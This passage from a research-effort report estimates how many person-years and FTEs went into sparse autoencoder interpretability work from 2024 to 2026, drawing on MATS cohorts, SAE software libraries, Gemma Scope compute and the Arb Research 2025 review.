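This estimate is too high because some fellows worked on more than one paper. Adam Karvonen and Can Rager, for example, are each on two. Counting each of the 16 people once gives 16 × 10 / 52, or 3.1 person-years. MATS asks fellows for 40 hours a week, with some exceptions, so it is reasonable to treat them as full-time, which it isn't for most author lists.

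Mentors' time adds little to the total. In Winter 2023–24, fellows reported communicating with their mentors for an average of three hours a week. At that rate, 16 fellows would have taken up 480 hours of mentors' time over ten weeks, or 0.2 person-years. This excludes any time mentors spent reading drafts on their own.

Many fellows then stay for an extension, which affects the total much more. After the winter programme, 36 scholars stayed for four months, from April to July 2024, according to MATS's retrospective. That is 57% of the cohort. If the same share of the 16 SAE fellows stayed that long and kept working on SAEs, they would add 3.0 person-years, bringing the total to 6.1.

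| Cohort | SAE fellows | Main programme | Extension | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 6–9 | 1.2–1.7 | 1.1–1.7 | 2.3–3.4 |
| Summer 2024 | 16–20 | 3.1–3.8 | 3.0–3.8 | 6.1–7.7 |
| **Both** | **22–29** | **4.2–5.6** | **4.2–5.5** | **8.4–11.1** |

*(Own calculation. Rows may not add up exactly because of rounding.)*

Nearly all of this work would have taken place in 2024. It comes to 20–26% of the 42 FTEs estimated earlier for all SAE research that year, a large share for two cohorts of one training programme. The 42 FTEs already include the fellows, because that estimate started from papers and their authors, so the two figures should not be added. Not all of the fellows' time necessarily counts as redirected effort, since only eight people in the winter cohort said that without MATS they would most likely have been doing mentored alignment research.

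The same calculation can't be done for 2025 because there is no figure for the share of fellows who worked on SAEs. The two cohorts that year had about 183 fellows between them, so each 10% working on SAEs would be about 18 people. By then MATS was offering extensions of 6 to 12 months. If 57% of fellows still took one, those 18 people would have done between 9 and 14 person-years of work, some of it in 2026. Forum posts from the extension of the Winter 2024–25 cohort show that at least some fellows were still training SAEs after the negative results of early 2025.

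These figures exclude the 20 people who did Nanda's training phase in late 2023 but did not become fellows. Twenty-four trainees received a stipend of $4,800, equal to a month's pay at the full-time rate, and 15 others, probably including people who audited the course, took part without one. If the stipend reflects the time involved, those 20 people each did about a month of training and research in interpretability, or 1.7 person-years in total, some of it on SAEs. A count of papers is very unlikely to include this work.

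### Projects that never became papers

Lists of outputs leave out failed projects, and many fellows don't appear on them. The winter list names 32 of 63 fellows, and the summer list names 50 of about 90 (own count). Some of the others may have published work that MATS did not list. But scholars in the 2024 extension had more time and had passed another round of selection, and even so a quarter of them published nothing, not even a forum post or some code. About 43% had work accepted at a conference.

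SAE projects were probably less likely to fail than others. Someone who designs a new SAE can train it, compare it with older designs on standard measures and write up the improvement within a few months. A project that tries to explain how a model does something may end with no explanation. Some mentors also tell fellows not to worry about publishing and to change topics often, so that they develop better judgement about what to work on. Both would make SAEs look more common on the list than they were among the projects, at least in 2024, when a new design was still easy to publish.

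Incomplete records bias the share in the other direction. *SAEBench*, the MATS project by Karvonen and colleagues, is on neither list. Its page on the MATS website does not list Eoin Farrell, Yeu-Tong Lau and Kola Ayonrinde as alumni, although all three were fellows on SAE papers from Summer 2024.

### Papers that arrive a cohort late

A fellow who started in January 2024 and took the extension would have stayed at MATS until late July, after the next cohort had arrived. Any paper could easily come out that autumn or later. BatchTopK, on the summer list, reached arXiv in December 2024, and *SAEBench* followed in March 2025. Fellows had finished most of the work before the bad news about SAEs came out, but counting by publication date might make it look as if they had ignored that news.

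Sorting by cohort avoids this only if MATS puts each paper with the right cohort. Seven fellows appear on both lists, which suggests that some winter papers ended up on the summer list. None of the seven is a fellow on an SAE paper, so there is no direct sign that this affected the SAE count. But the numbers are small. If three of the summer's SAE papers belonged to the winter, SAEs would make up 27% of the winter outputs and 25% of the summer ones, and the apparent rise would disappear.

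The dates on the lists can't settle this. Every paper on the summer list is dated December 2025, a year after BatchTopK came out, so these are probably the dates when someone added or updated the entries.

### Records that would settle the question

MATS almost certainly has the records needed to replace these estimates with a proper count. Fellows submit a research plan halfway through the programme and present their work at the end, whether or not it succeeded. The Summer 2025 symposium had a poster session that covered every fellow's project. A list of poster titles for each cohort, with the fellows' names and the length of any extension, would give the SAE share without the bias towards successful projects.

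MATS also seems to have a better list of publications than the one on its website. *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, an analysis of its admissions data, mentions a tracker with 584 entries for the cohorts from Winter 2023–24 onwards. Matching the tracker to the research plans would show how often SAE projects led to papers compared with other interpretability projects, and how long they took.

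For SPAR, LASR Labs and AI Safety Camp, the useful records would be lists of the projects that went ahead, with each project's team size, number of weeks and hours per week. Lists of advertised projects would not be enough, since some may never find a team. Hours matter because a part-time project with five people can involve less work than one MATS fellowship. Constellation, an AI safety office in Berkeley, ran two more programmes alongside MATS in the winter of 2023–24. Its records would be needed too, because some MATS mentors said they would otherwise have taught in another programme.

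## What do code libraries and released dictionaries show?

A few people wrote and maintained most of the shared software for SAEs. SAELens, the library with the fullest public records, probably took less than 10 person-years of work in 2024 and 2025 (own calculation, explained below). The largest public collections of trained SAEs didn't need many people either, but they used huge amounts of computing power and storage, which don't show up in counts of people and papers.

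### The main tools

SAELens is a Python library for training SAEs, loading pretrained ones and examining their features. Joseph Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin maintain it. The first packaged version came out on 6 April 2024, according to piwheels' *sae-lens* page. Development had started earlier, since the change that set up the package was already number 66 in the project's sequence of issues and pull requests, according to a changelog copied by Safety CLI.

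Sam Marks and Aaron Mueller released dictionary_learning, a training library, and some SAEs for Pythia-70m, a small open language model. Their post, *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure*, has a correction dated February 2024, so the first release was before that. Adam Karvonen also helped develop the code. It can train several SAE designs, including TopK and JumpReLU, according to SourcePulse's *dictionary_learning* page.

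EleutherAI's sparsify library trains TopK SAEs and transcoders on models from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Ecosyste.ms lists the library's creation date as 24 May 2024.

People can use Neuronpedia to look up a feature, read the text that activates it and try steering a model with it. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) cites Neuronpedia as a 2023 work by Johnny Lin and Joseph Bloom.

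The table adds TransformerLens for comparison. It is a general library for mechanistic interpretability, and it dates from 2022.

| Tool | First release | Contributors | Versions | Stars on GitHub | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAELens | April 2024 | 58 (December 2025) | 239 (May 2026) | 53 (June 2024), 313 (April 2025), 1,220 (February 2026) | 2,577 a month (June 2024), 16,800 a month (April 2025), 18,241 a week (May 2026) |
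| dictionary_learning | By February 2024 | 3 named developers | 1 (April 2025) | 253 (April 2025), 322 (February 2026) | 194 a month (April 2025) |
| sparsify | May 2024 | – | – | 414 (January 2025) | – |
| Neuronpedia | 2023 | – | – | – | – |
| TransformerLens | 2022 | 90 (September 2024) | 63 (May 2026) | 1,418 (September 2024) | 19,350 a week (May 2026) |

The contributor count for SAELens is from its project page, *SAELens* (Bloom, Tigges and colleagues, 2024). Most of the other figures are from sites that track software packages. They include Ecosyste.ms' pages *sae-lens* for June 2024 and *pypi.org "sparse-autoencoders" keyword* for April 2025, SourcePulse's *SAELens* page for February 2026, and DepScope's *sae-lens* and *transformer-lens* pages for May 2026. The September 2024 figures are from Snyk's *transformer-lens* page.

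### What the figures measure

A GitHub star is a bookmark that a user adds with one click, so it measures only interest. Downloads are closer to a measure of use, but they include automated installs. A project that tests its code after every change may reinstall SAELens each time, and so may a student who reopens an online notebook.

The two measures can give very different results. In April 2025 SAELens had 1.2 times as many stars as dictionary_learning but 87 times as many downloads (own calculation). Part of the gap exists because the packaged version of dictionary_learning was only two months old and the download count leaves out anyone who copied the code directly from GitHub.

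Downloads also grew much faster than research output. SAELens downloads were running at about 78,000 a month in May 2026, 4.7 times the April 2025 figure (own calculation), while the number of papers was roughly flat between 2025 and 2026. Some of the extra downloads may come from people who use SAEs without publishing, but the increase does not mean that research grew nearly fivefold.

Releases and commits (individual changes to the code) reflect the work of the people who maintain a library. No yearly commit totals were found for these tools, but SAELens had 114 releases in 2024 and 37 from January to 18 July 2025, based on the dates on piwheels (own count). The numbers are high because the maintainers automated the publishing of new versions, four of which came out on 22 October 2024.

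The amount of work in a release varies widely. Version 6.20.0, from 27 October 2025, added a new type of SAE. According to decoderesearch's *Releases* (2025), version 6.20.1, from the next day, only changed how the library is published. A note for 6.20.0 reads "clauded temporal SAE integration", which suggests that a contributor had the AI model Claude write some of the code. If so, even a large change may have taken little human time.

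### How many people did the work?

GitHub's contributor count includes anyone whose change the maintainers accepted, even if it corrected one line. Records of who proposed changes give a better idea of how concentrated the work was. EleutherAI has a second SAE library, sae-auto-interp, which uses a language model to write explanations of features. Ecosyste.ms recorded 34 proposed changes to it in the year to November 2024, all from five people. Members of EleutherAI's GitHub organisation or people with a formal role in the project proposed 31 of them.

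TransformerLens had a wider group of contributors. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / TransformerLensOrg / TransformerLens issue stats* page lists 102 proposed changes from 36 people in the year to July 2025. That is about three per person, compared with about seven for sae-auto-interp.

There is no such breakdown for SAELens, but a rough estimate is possible from its four maintainers and 58 contributors. The estimate assumes that all four maintainers worked on it for the 21 months from the first release to the end of 2025, and that each of the other 54 contributors spent a week on it. The total would be 2.8 person-years (1.75 + 1.04) if the maintainers gave it a quarter of their time, and 8.0 (7 + 1.04) if they worked on it full-time (own calculation).

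That is 3% to 8% of the roughly 105 person-years estimated earlier for all SAE research in 2024 and 2025. Counting all 58 contributors as full-time would give 102 person-years for this one library, nearly as much as the whole estimate. Even the lower figures overlap with the estimate from papers, because the same people often write both code and papers.

### Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2

The biggest public releases of trained SAEs are Google DeepMind's two collections, Gemma Scope from August 2024 and Gemma Scope 2 from December 2025.

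| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Gemma 2, three sizes | Gemma 3, five sizes, each in a base and a chat version |
| SAEs | Over 2,000 | At least 4,500 (own calculation) |
| Transcoders | One set | At least 3,000 (own calculation) |
| Parameters trained | Hundreds of billions | Over 1 trillion |
| Data stored | About 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) | About 110 petabytes |
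| Training compute | Over 20% of GPT-3's | No figure given |
| Authors | 10 | 6 |

The 2,000 SAEs in the first collection include several versions of each SAE with different levels of sparsity. The earlier figure of over 400 excludes these versions and is consistent with what Lieberum and colleagues trained. They trained SAEs at three places in each of the 68 layers across the two smaller models, with two dictionary sizes, which gives 3 × 68 × 2 = 408 (own calculation).

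Neither the paper on Gemma Scope 2 nor the announcement gives a total number of SAEs, but McDougall and colleagues list what they trained for each model. They name the layer halfway through each one, and doubling these gives 18, 26, 34, 48 and 62 layers, or 188 in all. Every layer has SAEs in three places, with two dictionary sizes and two levels of sparsity, for both the base and the chat model:

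$$188 \times 3 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 = 4{,}512$$

Each layer also has eight transcoders per model version, which adds another 3,008. These totals leave out extra SAEs and transcoders at four depths in each model, as well as crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders. The storage and parameter figures come from Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). The company says the collection is, to its knowledge, the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI laboratory.

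### Compute as an input

Computing power is a real input to research because chips that train SAEs can't do something else at the same time, and a laboratory could have spent the money on more staff. The Gemma Scope paper has enough detail to work out the cost of a single SAE. For one with about 131,000 features, eight of Google's TPUv3 chips took 45 milliseconds to process a batch of 4,096 activations. Training on 8 billion activations would therefore take about a day (own calculation):

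$$\frac{8 \times 10^9}{4096} \times 0.045 \text{ s} \approx 88{,}000 \text{ s} \approx 24 \text{ hours}$$

At that rate, training 2,000 SAEs would take eight chips more than five years. This only gives a sense of scale, since most of the SAEs in the main release were smaller, and it leaves out the computing needed to run Gemma 2 to produce the activations. The team saved the activations on disk because storing them for 10 to 100 days typically cost at least ten times less than producing them again. The activations from one place in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model took up about 100 tebibytes.

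An engineer who has written the code to train one SAE can use it to train hundreds, so staff time grows much more slowly than computing time. From the first collection to the second, the stored data grew nearly fivefold while the number of authors fell from ten to six. McDougall led the writing and most of the project. He adapted training code that Tom Lieberum and Vikrant Varma had designed and a tutorial by Lewis Smith. Varma and Smith are not among the second paper's authors.

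The choice of method can also raise the compute without adding any people. In a straightforward implementation of a cross-layer transcoder, compute grows with the square of the number of layers, so a model with 26 layers has a factor of 676 instead of 26. McDougall and colleagues used special code to keep the growth roughly proportional to the number of layers, but still trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models.

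### How shared SAEs save work

Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope because the cost of training a full set of SAEs was limiting research outside industry. Researchers who download ready-made SAEs, as Ferrando and colleagues did for their study of hallucination, skip the training, the storage and much of the engineering. *Llama Scope* (2024) added 256 SAEs for a Meta model, and Karvonen and colleagues also released theirs.

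If a suitable set of SAEs takes *t* months of someone's time to make and *k* papers use it, sharing saves up to:

$$(k - 1) \times t$$

If the work takes one person-month and twenty papers share it, the saving would be 19 person-months. The true saving is probably smaller, because some of those researchers would otherwise have trained a few small SAEs or chosen a different project. Sharing can therefore reduce the work in each paper but increase the total, by making SAE research possible for people who couldn't otherwise have done it.

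This weakens the earlier estimate that SAE research effort grew by about 50% between 2024 and 2025, because that estimate is only right if the average paper took as long in both years. If ready-made SAEs cut that time by a fifth, effort would have grown by only about 20% (1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, own calculation).

Nobody seems to have measured how much time the code libraries and released dictionaries saved, or how many people used them. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* page on Hugging Face doesn't track downloads. The time saved is also limited because SAEs for one model generally can't be reused on another. Google DeepMind had to train a new set when it moved from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, although it made the SAEs for the chat models by adjusting those for the base models.

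### Did SAE tools grow faster than general ones?

Use of SAELens probably grew faster than use of TransformerLens. SAELens started in April 2024, when TransformerLens was already about two years old, and had nearly as many weekly downloads by May 2026. But the two counts overlap, because SAELens requires TransformerLens and a new installation normally downloads both. If every SAELens download also fetched TransformerLens, only about 1,100 of the 19,350 weekly downloads of TransformerLens would be unrelated to SAELens (own calculation). The real number is probably higher, since many computers that install SAELens already have a copy of TransformerLens.

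Release dates are a better guide to the maintainers' activity, and both libraries slowed down over the same period. SAELens had 75 releases in the second half of 2024 and 29 in the first half of 2025, a fall of 61%. The dates on piwheels' *transformer-lens* page give 16 and 7 for the same periods, a fall of 56% (own count). The similar fall for *transformer-lens*, a general library, weakens the case that SAELens slowed down in reaction to the negative results of early 2025. The timing also weakens it, because SAELens went from 17 releases in November 2024 to three in December, before most of the negative results came out.

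### Were the SAE libraries still maintained in 2026?

SAELens had 151 versions by 18 July 2025 and 239 by 1 May 2026. Its maintainers published about nine a month between those dates, up from fewer than six a month earlier in 2025 (own calculation). Chanin also co-wrote a January 2026 Neuronpedia post with news about the library, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026).

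Neuronpedia also announced more SAEs in May and June 2026, but some of its work that year was on interpretability more broadly. In June it launched a tool for exploring over 36,000 attention heads in 37 models, and its latest post, from 31 August, introduced a general interpretability engine.

The available data don't show whether anyone was still maintaining dictionary_learning and sparsify. At least one early SAE library had stopped receiving proposed changes. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / ai-safety-foundation / sparse_autoencoder issue stats* page lists 120 over the project's lifetime, but none in the year to November 2025.

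## How large was the effort next to all interpretability work, and how much was redirected?

By this report's own count, explained below, work on SAEs made up about a quarter of the interpretability research listed in Arb Research's 2025 review of AI safety, and about half of the part aimed at reverse-engineering models. The review's staff estimates give a lower share, around 11% of everyone working on interpretability. Perhaps two-thirds of the SAE work in 2024 was done by people who would otherwise have done other interpretability research, though that figure is mostly guesswork.

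### How many papers are there on mechanistic interpretability?

Two studies have counted mechanistic interpretability papers. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched Web of Science, a database of journals and conference proceedings, for the phrase "mechanistic interpretability". They found 3 publications from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, collected 80,814 papers from the main programmes of five large AI conferences and labelled them by topic. They labelled 13 papers from 2023 as mechanistic interpretability, 27 from 2024 and 100 from 2025. These papers came from three of the five conferences.

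The counts of 23 and 100 differ mostly because they are for different years. In the two years that both studies cover, one found 9 papers and then 23, and the other found 13 and then 27. This close agreement is partly luck, because the two methods miss different papers.

Like keyword searches for SAE papers, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's searches missed relevant work and returned irrelevant results. The irrelevant results came from biologists, physicists and engineers, who also write about mechanisms. In PubMed, a medical database, the search mostly returned papers such as one combining machine learning with a mechanistic model of brain tumours. In Web of Science, the results were accurate but few, and the main problem was missed work. The figures also don't quite agree, since Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report 24 results for the phrase on 17 April 2025, but their yearly figures for 2022–2024 add up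 to 35.

Khanbayov and Kurban avoid papers about tumours by starting from AI conferences, but their method still depends on wording. Their software picks key phrases from each paper's title and any author-supplied keywords, then merges phrases with the same meaning. A paper called *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* could easily end up without the mechanistic interpretability label. They also leave out workshop papers.

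The choice of label can change a count a lot. For 2025, Khanbayov and Kurban found 3,720 papers with a keyword containing "language model", but about 1,296 under the single label "large language models". Nobody has pooled the labels for circuits, SAEs and mechanistic interpretability in the same way, so the count of 100 is probably well below the number of papers a specialist would include.

The 3.7-fold rise is also an imperfect measure of growth in research. The five conferences accepted 38% more papers in 2025 than in 2024 (own calculation), which explains a small part of the rise. Researchers may also have started using the term "mechanistic interpretability" for work they would previously have called something else. Probing, for example, is older than mechanistic interpretability, but researchers now often class it as a mechanistic method.

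### Why the choice of total matters so much

The table below divides counts of SAE work by several possible totals. The yearly SAE counts, 24 works for 2024 and 45 for 2025, are corrected figures from the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues. The last row uses all 138 studies in that survey.

| Total | Size | SAE works | SAE works as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mechanistic interpretability" in Web of Science, 2024 | 23 | 24 | 104% |
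| Conference papers with that label, 2025 | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| "Explainable artificial intelligence" in Web of Science, 2024 | 1,963 | 24 | 1.2% |
| All papers at the five conferences, 2025 | 19,800 | 45 | 0.2% |
| Studies in a database on mechanistic interpretability, 2026 | About 13,000 | 138 | 1.1% |

*(Own calculation.)*

The share in the first row exceeds 100% because its two numbers come from different sources. Many of the 24 SAE works are not among the 23 publications in Web of Science. The 45% in the second row has the same flaw, but it looks plausible enough that someone might quote it.

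Explainable AI is a much larger field than mechanistic interpretability. Much of this research explains individual decisions, for example by showing which details of a patient's record led a model to a diagnosis. It is interpretability in the ordinary sense of the word, though people who worry that SAEs took over interpretability probably don't have it in mind.

The figure of 13,000 studies comes from *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system for research on mechanisms inside models. Its developers selected papers from a very large literature database and added some research blogs. A broad definition suited them because they wanted the system to have plenty of material. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) reports a similar figure, 14,676 papers on interpretability in language processing, but this counts all the search results before they were checked for relevance.

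### The share in the 2025 Shallow review

A usable estimate of SAEs' share of interpretability work requires a single source that covers both SAEs and the rest of the field. The 2025 review by Arb Research does this in its section on "white-box safety", the review's term for safety research that looks inside models. The section lists 14 research agendas, of which Sparse Coding is the closest to SAEs.

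| Agenda | Estimated FTEs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | 100–200 | 33 |
| **Sparse coding** | **50–100** | **44** |
| Monitoring concepts | 50–100 | 11 |
| Data attribution | 30–60 | 12 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 | 3 |
| Other interpretability | 30–60 | 19 |
| Activation engineering | 20–100 | 15 |
| Extracting latent knowledge | 20–40 | 9 |
| Lie and deception detectors | 10–50 | 11 |
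| Learning dynamics | 10–50 | 14 |
| Representation structure and geometry | 10–50 | 13 |
| Model diffing | 10–30 | 9 |
| Causal abstractions | 10–30 | 3 |
| Human inductive biases | 4 | 6 |
| **Total (own sum)** | **384–934** | **202** |

Sparse coding has 44 of the 202 outputs, or 22%. For staff, the middle of its range is 75 FTEs and the middle of the total is 659:

$$\frac{75}{659} \approx 11\%$$

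The lowest possible share combines the bottom of the sparse coding range with the top of all the others, and the highest does the reverse:

$$\frac{50}{50 + 834} \approx 6\% \qquad \frac{100}{100 + 334} \approx 23\%$$

It would be wrong to divide 100 by 384, because the 384 already assumes that only 50 people worked on sparse coding.

The share reaches either extreme only if the reviewers were wrong in one direction about SAEs and in the other direction about nearly everything else. If every value in each range is equally likely and the errors are unrelated, the share has a 90% chance of being between about 8% and 15% (own calculation). Errors that affect every agenda in the same proportion would not change the share, so it would still be 11% if the reviewers had underestimated every agenda by half.

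The total probably counts some people more than once. Shallow Review describes the relation between agendas, papers and organisations as "messy" and "many-to-many", so its ranges were not meant to be added up. Nora Belrose, Atticus Geiger, Aaron Mueller and Eric Michaud all have papers under sparse coding and at least one other white-box agenda. The entries for pragmatic interpretability and other interpretability have the same list of ten names and the same estimate of 30–60 FTEs, which suggests that one was copied from the other. Counting that estimate once raises the SAE share from 11% to 12%.

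Sparse coding's share depends more on which agendas count as interpretability than on any of the factors above. The four that most closely fit this report's definition of mechanistic interpretability are reverse engineering, sparse coding, model diffing and causal abstractions. Together they have 170–360 FTEs. Sparse coding makes up 28% of that total at the midpoints of the estimates, and 16% to 45% at the extremes (own calculation).

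### Correcting the list of outputs

The outputs have titles, so they are easier to check than the staff estimates. The table starts with the review's own figures and applies one correction at a time, using the broad count.

| Correction | SAE works | All white-box works | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures in the review's headings | 44 | 202 | 22% |
| Count the titles actually listed | 43 | 195 | 22% |
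| Remove repeated listings | 43 | 185 | 23% |
| Move two other methods out of the SAE column | 41 | 185 | 22% |
| Add five SAE works from other agendas | 46 | 185 | 25% |

*(Own count, mostly from titles.)*

Nine works appear under more than one white-box agenda, and one of them, a post on applications of deception probes, appears under three. Removing the ten extra listings barely changes the SAE share, because only one of the nine works, the crosscoder paper by Julian Minder and colleagues, is about SAEs or their variants.

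The two works that leave the SAE column stay in the total because they are still interpretability research. One is the matrix factorisation paper by Shafran and colleagues, which both counts exclude as a rival method. The other is a paper on ITDA, a technique that also breaks activations into parts but that the paper's title presents as a separate approach.

The five additions are SAE works that the reviewers filed by purpose. Three are crosscoder projects, two filed under model diffing and one, which follows features through a model's training, under learning dynamics. The other two are papers on steering models, filed under activation engineering. One steers by targeting SAE features and the other steers in "sparse spaces". A generous count would add a sixth work, the experiment in which teams looked for a hidden goal, which is filed under pragmatic interpretability.

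Some of these decisions are debatable. Dropping three borderline works, such as a general toolkit for vision models, would lower the SAE share to 23%, while adding four more that use SAEs as one tool among several would raise it to 27%. The total is also debatable because it includes two agendas that are not obviously about a model's internals. Data attribution traces a model's behaviour to its training data, and the agenda on human inductive biases compares AI systems with people. Excluding both would raise the share to 28%.

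The two choices that change the result most are the ones this reference has kept returning to:

- With the narrow count, only about 19 of the 185 works are about SAEs themselves, which is 10%.
- With the broad count but only the four mechanistic agendas, SAEs account for 43 of 84 works, or 51%.

Someone could therefore correctly calculate from the same list of papers that SAEs were a tenth of the field or half of it.

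These shares all apply to safety research, which is mostly what the reviewers searched for. Some other interpretability researchers also use SAEs, but most of the 1,963 publications on explainable AI presumably don't, so including those publications would lower the share towards a few per cent.

### Why is the share of papers twice the share of staff?

Sparse coding has a quarter of the works after correction but only a ninth of the estimated staff. By the review's own figures, it has about 1.7 FTEs per output, compared with an average of 3.7 for the other 13 agendas (own calculation).

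SAEs may really have had a larger share of papers than of staff. New designs were quick to test and ready-made dictionaries saved work, so SAE researchers could have finished more papers in the same time. If so, the staff share is the better measure of effort, because a count of papers exaggerates the share of the field's time spent on SAEs.

The gap between the SAE shares of staff and works may also come from the staff estimates. Pragmatic interpretability has three outputs for 30–60 FTEs, or about 15 people per output, and monitoring concepts has 11 outputs for 50–100 FTEs. Either these agendas had many people whose work isn't on the list, or the reviewers' estimates were too high. Lowering the estimates for other agendas would bring the SAE share of staff closer to the 25% share of works. Since there is no clear reason to favor either explanation, a fair estimate is that SAEs received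 between 10% and 25% of the effort in safety-related interpretability in 2025.

Dividing the effort on SAEs by Stephen McAleese's figure of 122 FTEs for interpretability organisations gives 41% to 82%, but that share isn't useful because many of the people who worked on SAEs aren't among the 122.

### What researchers said at the time

In 2024 Neel Nanda wrote that SAEs were "a really big deal" in mechanistic interpretability and "where a lot of the top teams are focused". He was answering a colleague's question, on the Slack channel of the Berkeley office Constellation, about how technical AI safety had changed since September 2023. The post *How the AI safety technical landscape has changed in the last year* collects the answers.

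Nanda was well placed to know, because he led one of those teams and mentored many of the newcomers. He had a reason to promote SAEs, but he is more believable because he said in the same sentence that they had yet to beat simpler methods convincingly on a real task. Still, "a lot of the top teams" could mean three or four groups of ten people, which fits the evidence from the large laboratories and is compatible with SAEs being a minority of the field. None of the other four people who answered the question mentioned interpretability, so nobody else in the post confirms or disputes his claim.

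Later that year he described SAEs as "a big focus of recent mechanistic interpretability work" in the abstract of a NeurIPS workshop talk, *Sparse Autoencoders* (Nanda, 2024). This repeats his earlier judgement, so it adds little evidence. In March 2025 his team speculated that the community had somewhat over-invested in SAEs, but that isn't independent evidence either.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso gives a more independent account in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*. He writes that mechanistic interpretability researchers were excited about SAEs in 2023 and especially in 2024, but that people now tell him SAEs don't work and imply that he should do something else. He thinks they have overcorrected. Arb Research lists his post among the critiques of sparse coding, although he wants the work to continue.

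Garriga-Alonso credits much of the boom to Nanda's charisma and the number of young people he mentored. The record of MATS projects supports this, since most of the SAE papers from summer 2024 involved Nanda or one of two other mentors.

Other parts of his account are less reliable. He says he didn't follow the peak of the excitement in 2024, so his account of that year is partly secondhand. He writes that two teams invented SAEs in 2023, but *Sparse Transformer* (2026) cites a 2022 post by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge on using them to undo superposition. He also says Google DeepMind's team was stopping work on SAEs, but it had only deprioritised fundamental research on them and later released Gemma Scope 2.

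Output stayed roughly flat from early 2025 into 2026, rather than collapsing as the word "bubble" suggests. Some prominent teams did become less enthusiastic, and outsiders hear about a field mainly from such teams, which may explain why the word caught on.

### Who would have done other interpretability research?

The share of work on SAEs measures gross effort. Redirected effort depends on what each person would have done if SAEs had not existed, which is represented by the fraction *q* in the earlier formula.

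Someone who traced circuits in language models in 2023 and trained SAEs in 2024 would very likely have kept working on circuits or something similar without SAEs. Their *q* is therefore close to 1, and nearly all of their SAE work was redirected.

For a newcomer whose first project was on SAEs, *q* depends on the alternatives available to them. Without SAEs, a MATS fellow would probably have worked on a different interpretability project with the same mentor. A student who started experimenting after finding an SAE tutorial online might have worked in another area of machine learning.

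SAEs may also have attracted people who would otherwise not have worked on interpretability. In 2024 Anthropic briefly released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its chatbot that constantly talked about the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had amplified one SAE feature. If a physicist changed careers after seeing it, *q* is zero for that person, because their effort was not diverted from other interpretability work.

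One way to sort people into these cases is to look up what early SAE researchers published in the year before their first SAE work. Other interpretability research suggests that they switched, and papers only in other fields suggest that they came to interpretability because of SAEs. Someone with no earlier publications is a newcomer, whose *q* could be anything.

The test can't show whether newcomers would otherwise have done other interpretability research, so someone would have to ask them. Suppose a sample has ten authors who spent equal time on SAEs, of whom four switched from other interpretability research, two came from other fields, and four were newcomers. Redirected effort is then 40% of the total if none of the newcomers would have done other interpretability research, and 80% if all of them would have.

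Nobody seems to have run this test on a proper sample. For three well-known researchers, the records are good enough to try:

- Arthur Conmy published ACDC, an automated method for finding circuits, in 2023. He was an author of the gated SAE paper in 2024. He switched.
- Sam Marks studied with Max Tegmark how Llama 2 represents whether a statement is true, shortly before he and Aaron Mueller released their SAE library. He switched too, or at least added SAEs to his other work.
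- Lee Sharkey was already working on SAEs in 2022, so the year before the founding papers of 2023 is too late a starting point for him.

Three people chosen because their records are easy to find can't represent the whole field. Famous researchers are more likely to have earlier publications, so this sample will contain too many people who switched and too few newcomers.

Someone who left SAEs for another interpretability method probably cared more about interpretability than about SAEs. Of the three people who wrote the 2022 post, two, Sharkey and Braun, stayed in interpretability. According to Garriga-Alonso, Sharkey's group gave up on SAEs for theoretical reasons and began to decompose a model's weights instead of its activations. The 2025 review lists three papers on this approach, each naming Sharkey or Braun, and in one case both, as an author. The only 2025 work under Millidge's first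 name is a post on keeping AI systems aligned while they improve themselves, which isn't interpretability.

### An estimate for 2024

The table below applies different assumed values of *q* to the 42 FTEs estimated earlier for 2024. The figures for Google DeepMind and MATS are roughly the middle of the ranges in previous sections.

| Group | FTEs on SAEs | *q*: low, middle, high | Redirected FTEs |
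|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's team | 6 | 0.9, 0.95, 1 | 5.4, 5.7, 6 |
| MATS fellows | 10 | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 5, 7, 9 |
| Everyone else | 26 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | 7.8, 15.6, 23.4 |
| **Total** | **42** | | **18, 28, 38** |

*(Own calculation.)*

Google DeepMind's value is high because its team was already doing other interpretability research and had no shortage of projects.

The value of *q* is less obvious for MATS. If SAEs had not existed, MATS would still have run, and its interpretability mentors would have filled their places with other interpretability projects. Few fellows in the winter cohort said they would otherwise have been doing mentored alignment research, but this describes what they would have done without MATS, not without SAEs, so it doesn't imply a low *q*. There is also some evidence that newcomers wanted to do interpretability anyway. *Mechanistic?* (2024) quotes a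 researcher who asked people not yet in doctoral programmes what excited them most and "overwhelmingly" heard mechanistic interpretability. This is only an anecdote, and by 2024 SAEs may have been part of the reason for their answer.

"Everyone else" covers Anthropic, OpenAI, university groups and independent researchers. Anthropic's interpretability team existed before it took up SAEs, so its *q* should be high, but a language-processing group that tried SAEs for one paper might otherwise have worked on something unrelated. The "everyone else" category accounts for about three-quarters of the difference between the low and high totals.

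The middle estimate is that 28 FTEs were redirected, or two-thirds of the total, with a range of 43% to 91%. If the same share applied in 2025, 50 of the 75 FTEs in the middle of the review's range would have been redirected. Without SAEs, the other 25 would not have been in interpretability, and the field would have had 634 people instead of 659. So even if all the redirected SAE work was a mistake, it would have taken about 8% of the field's time in 2025 (50 of 634), though it took a much larger share of a few teams' time in 2024.

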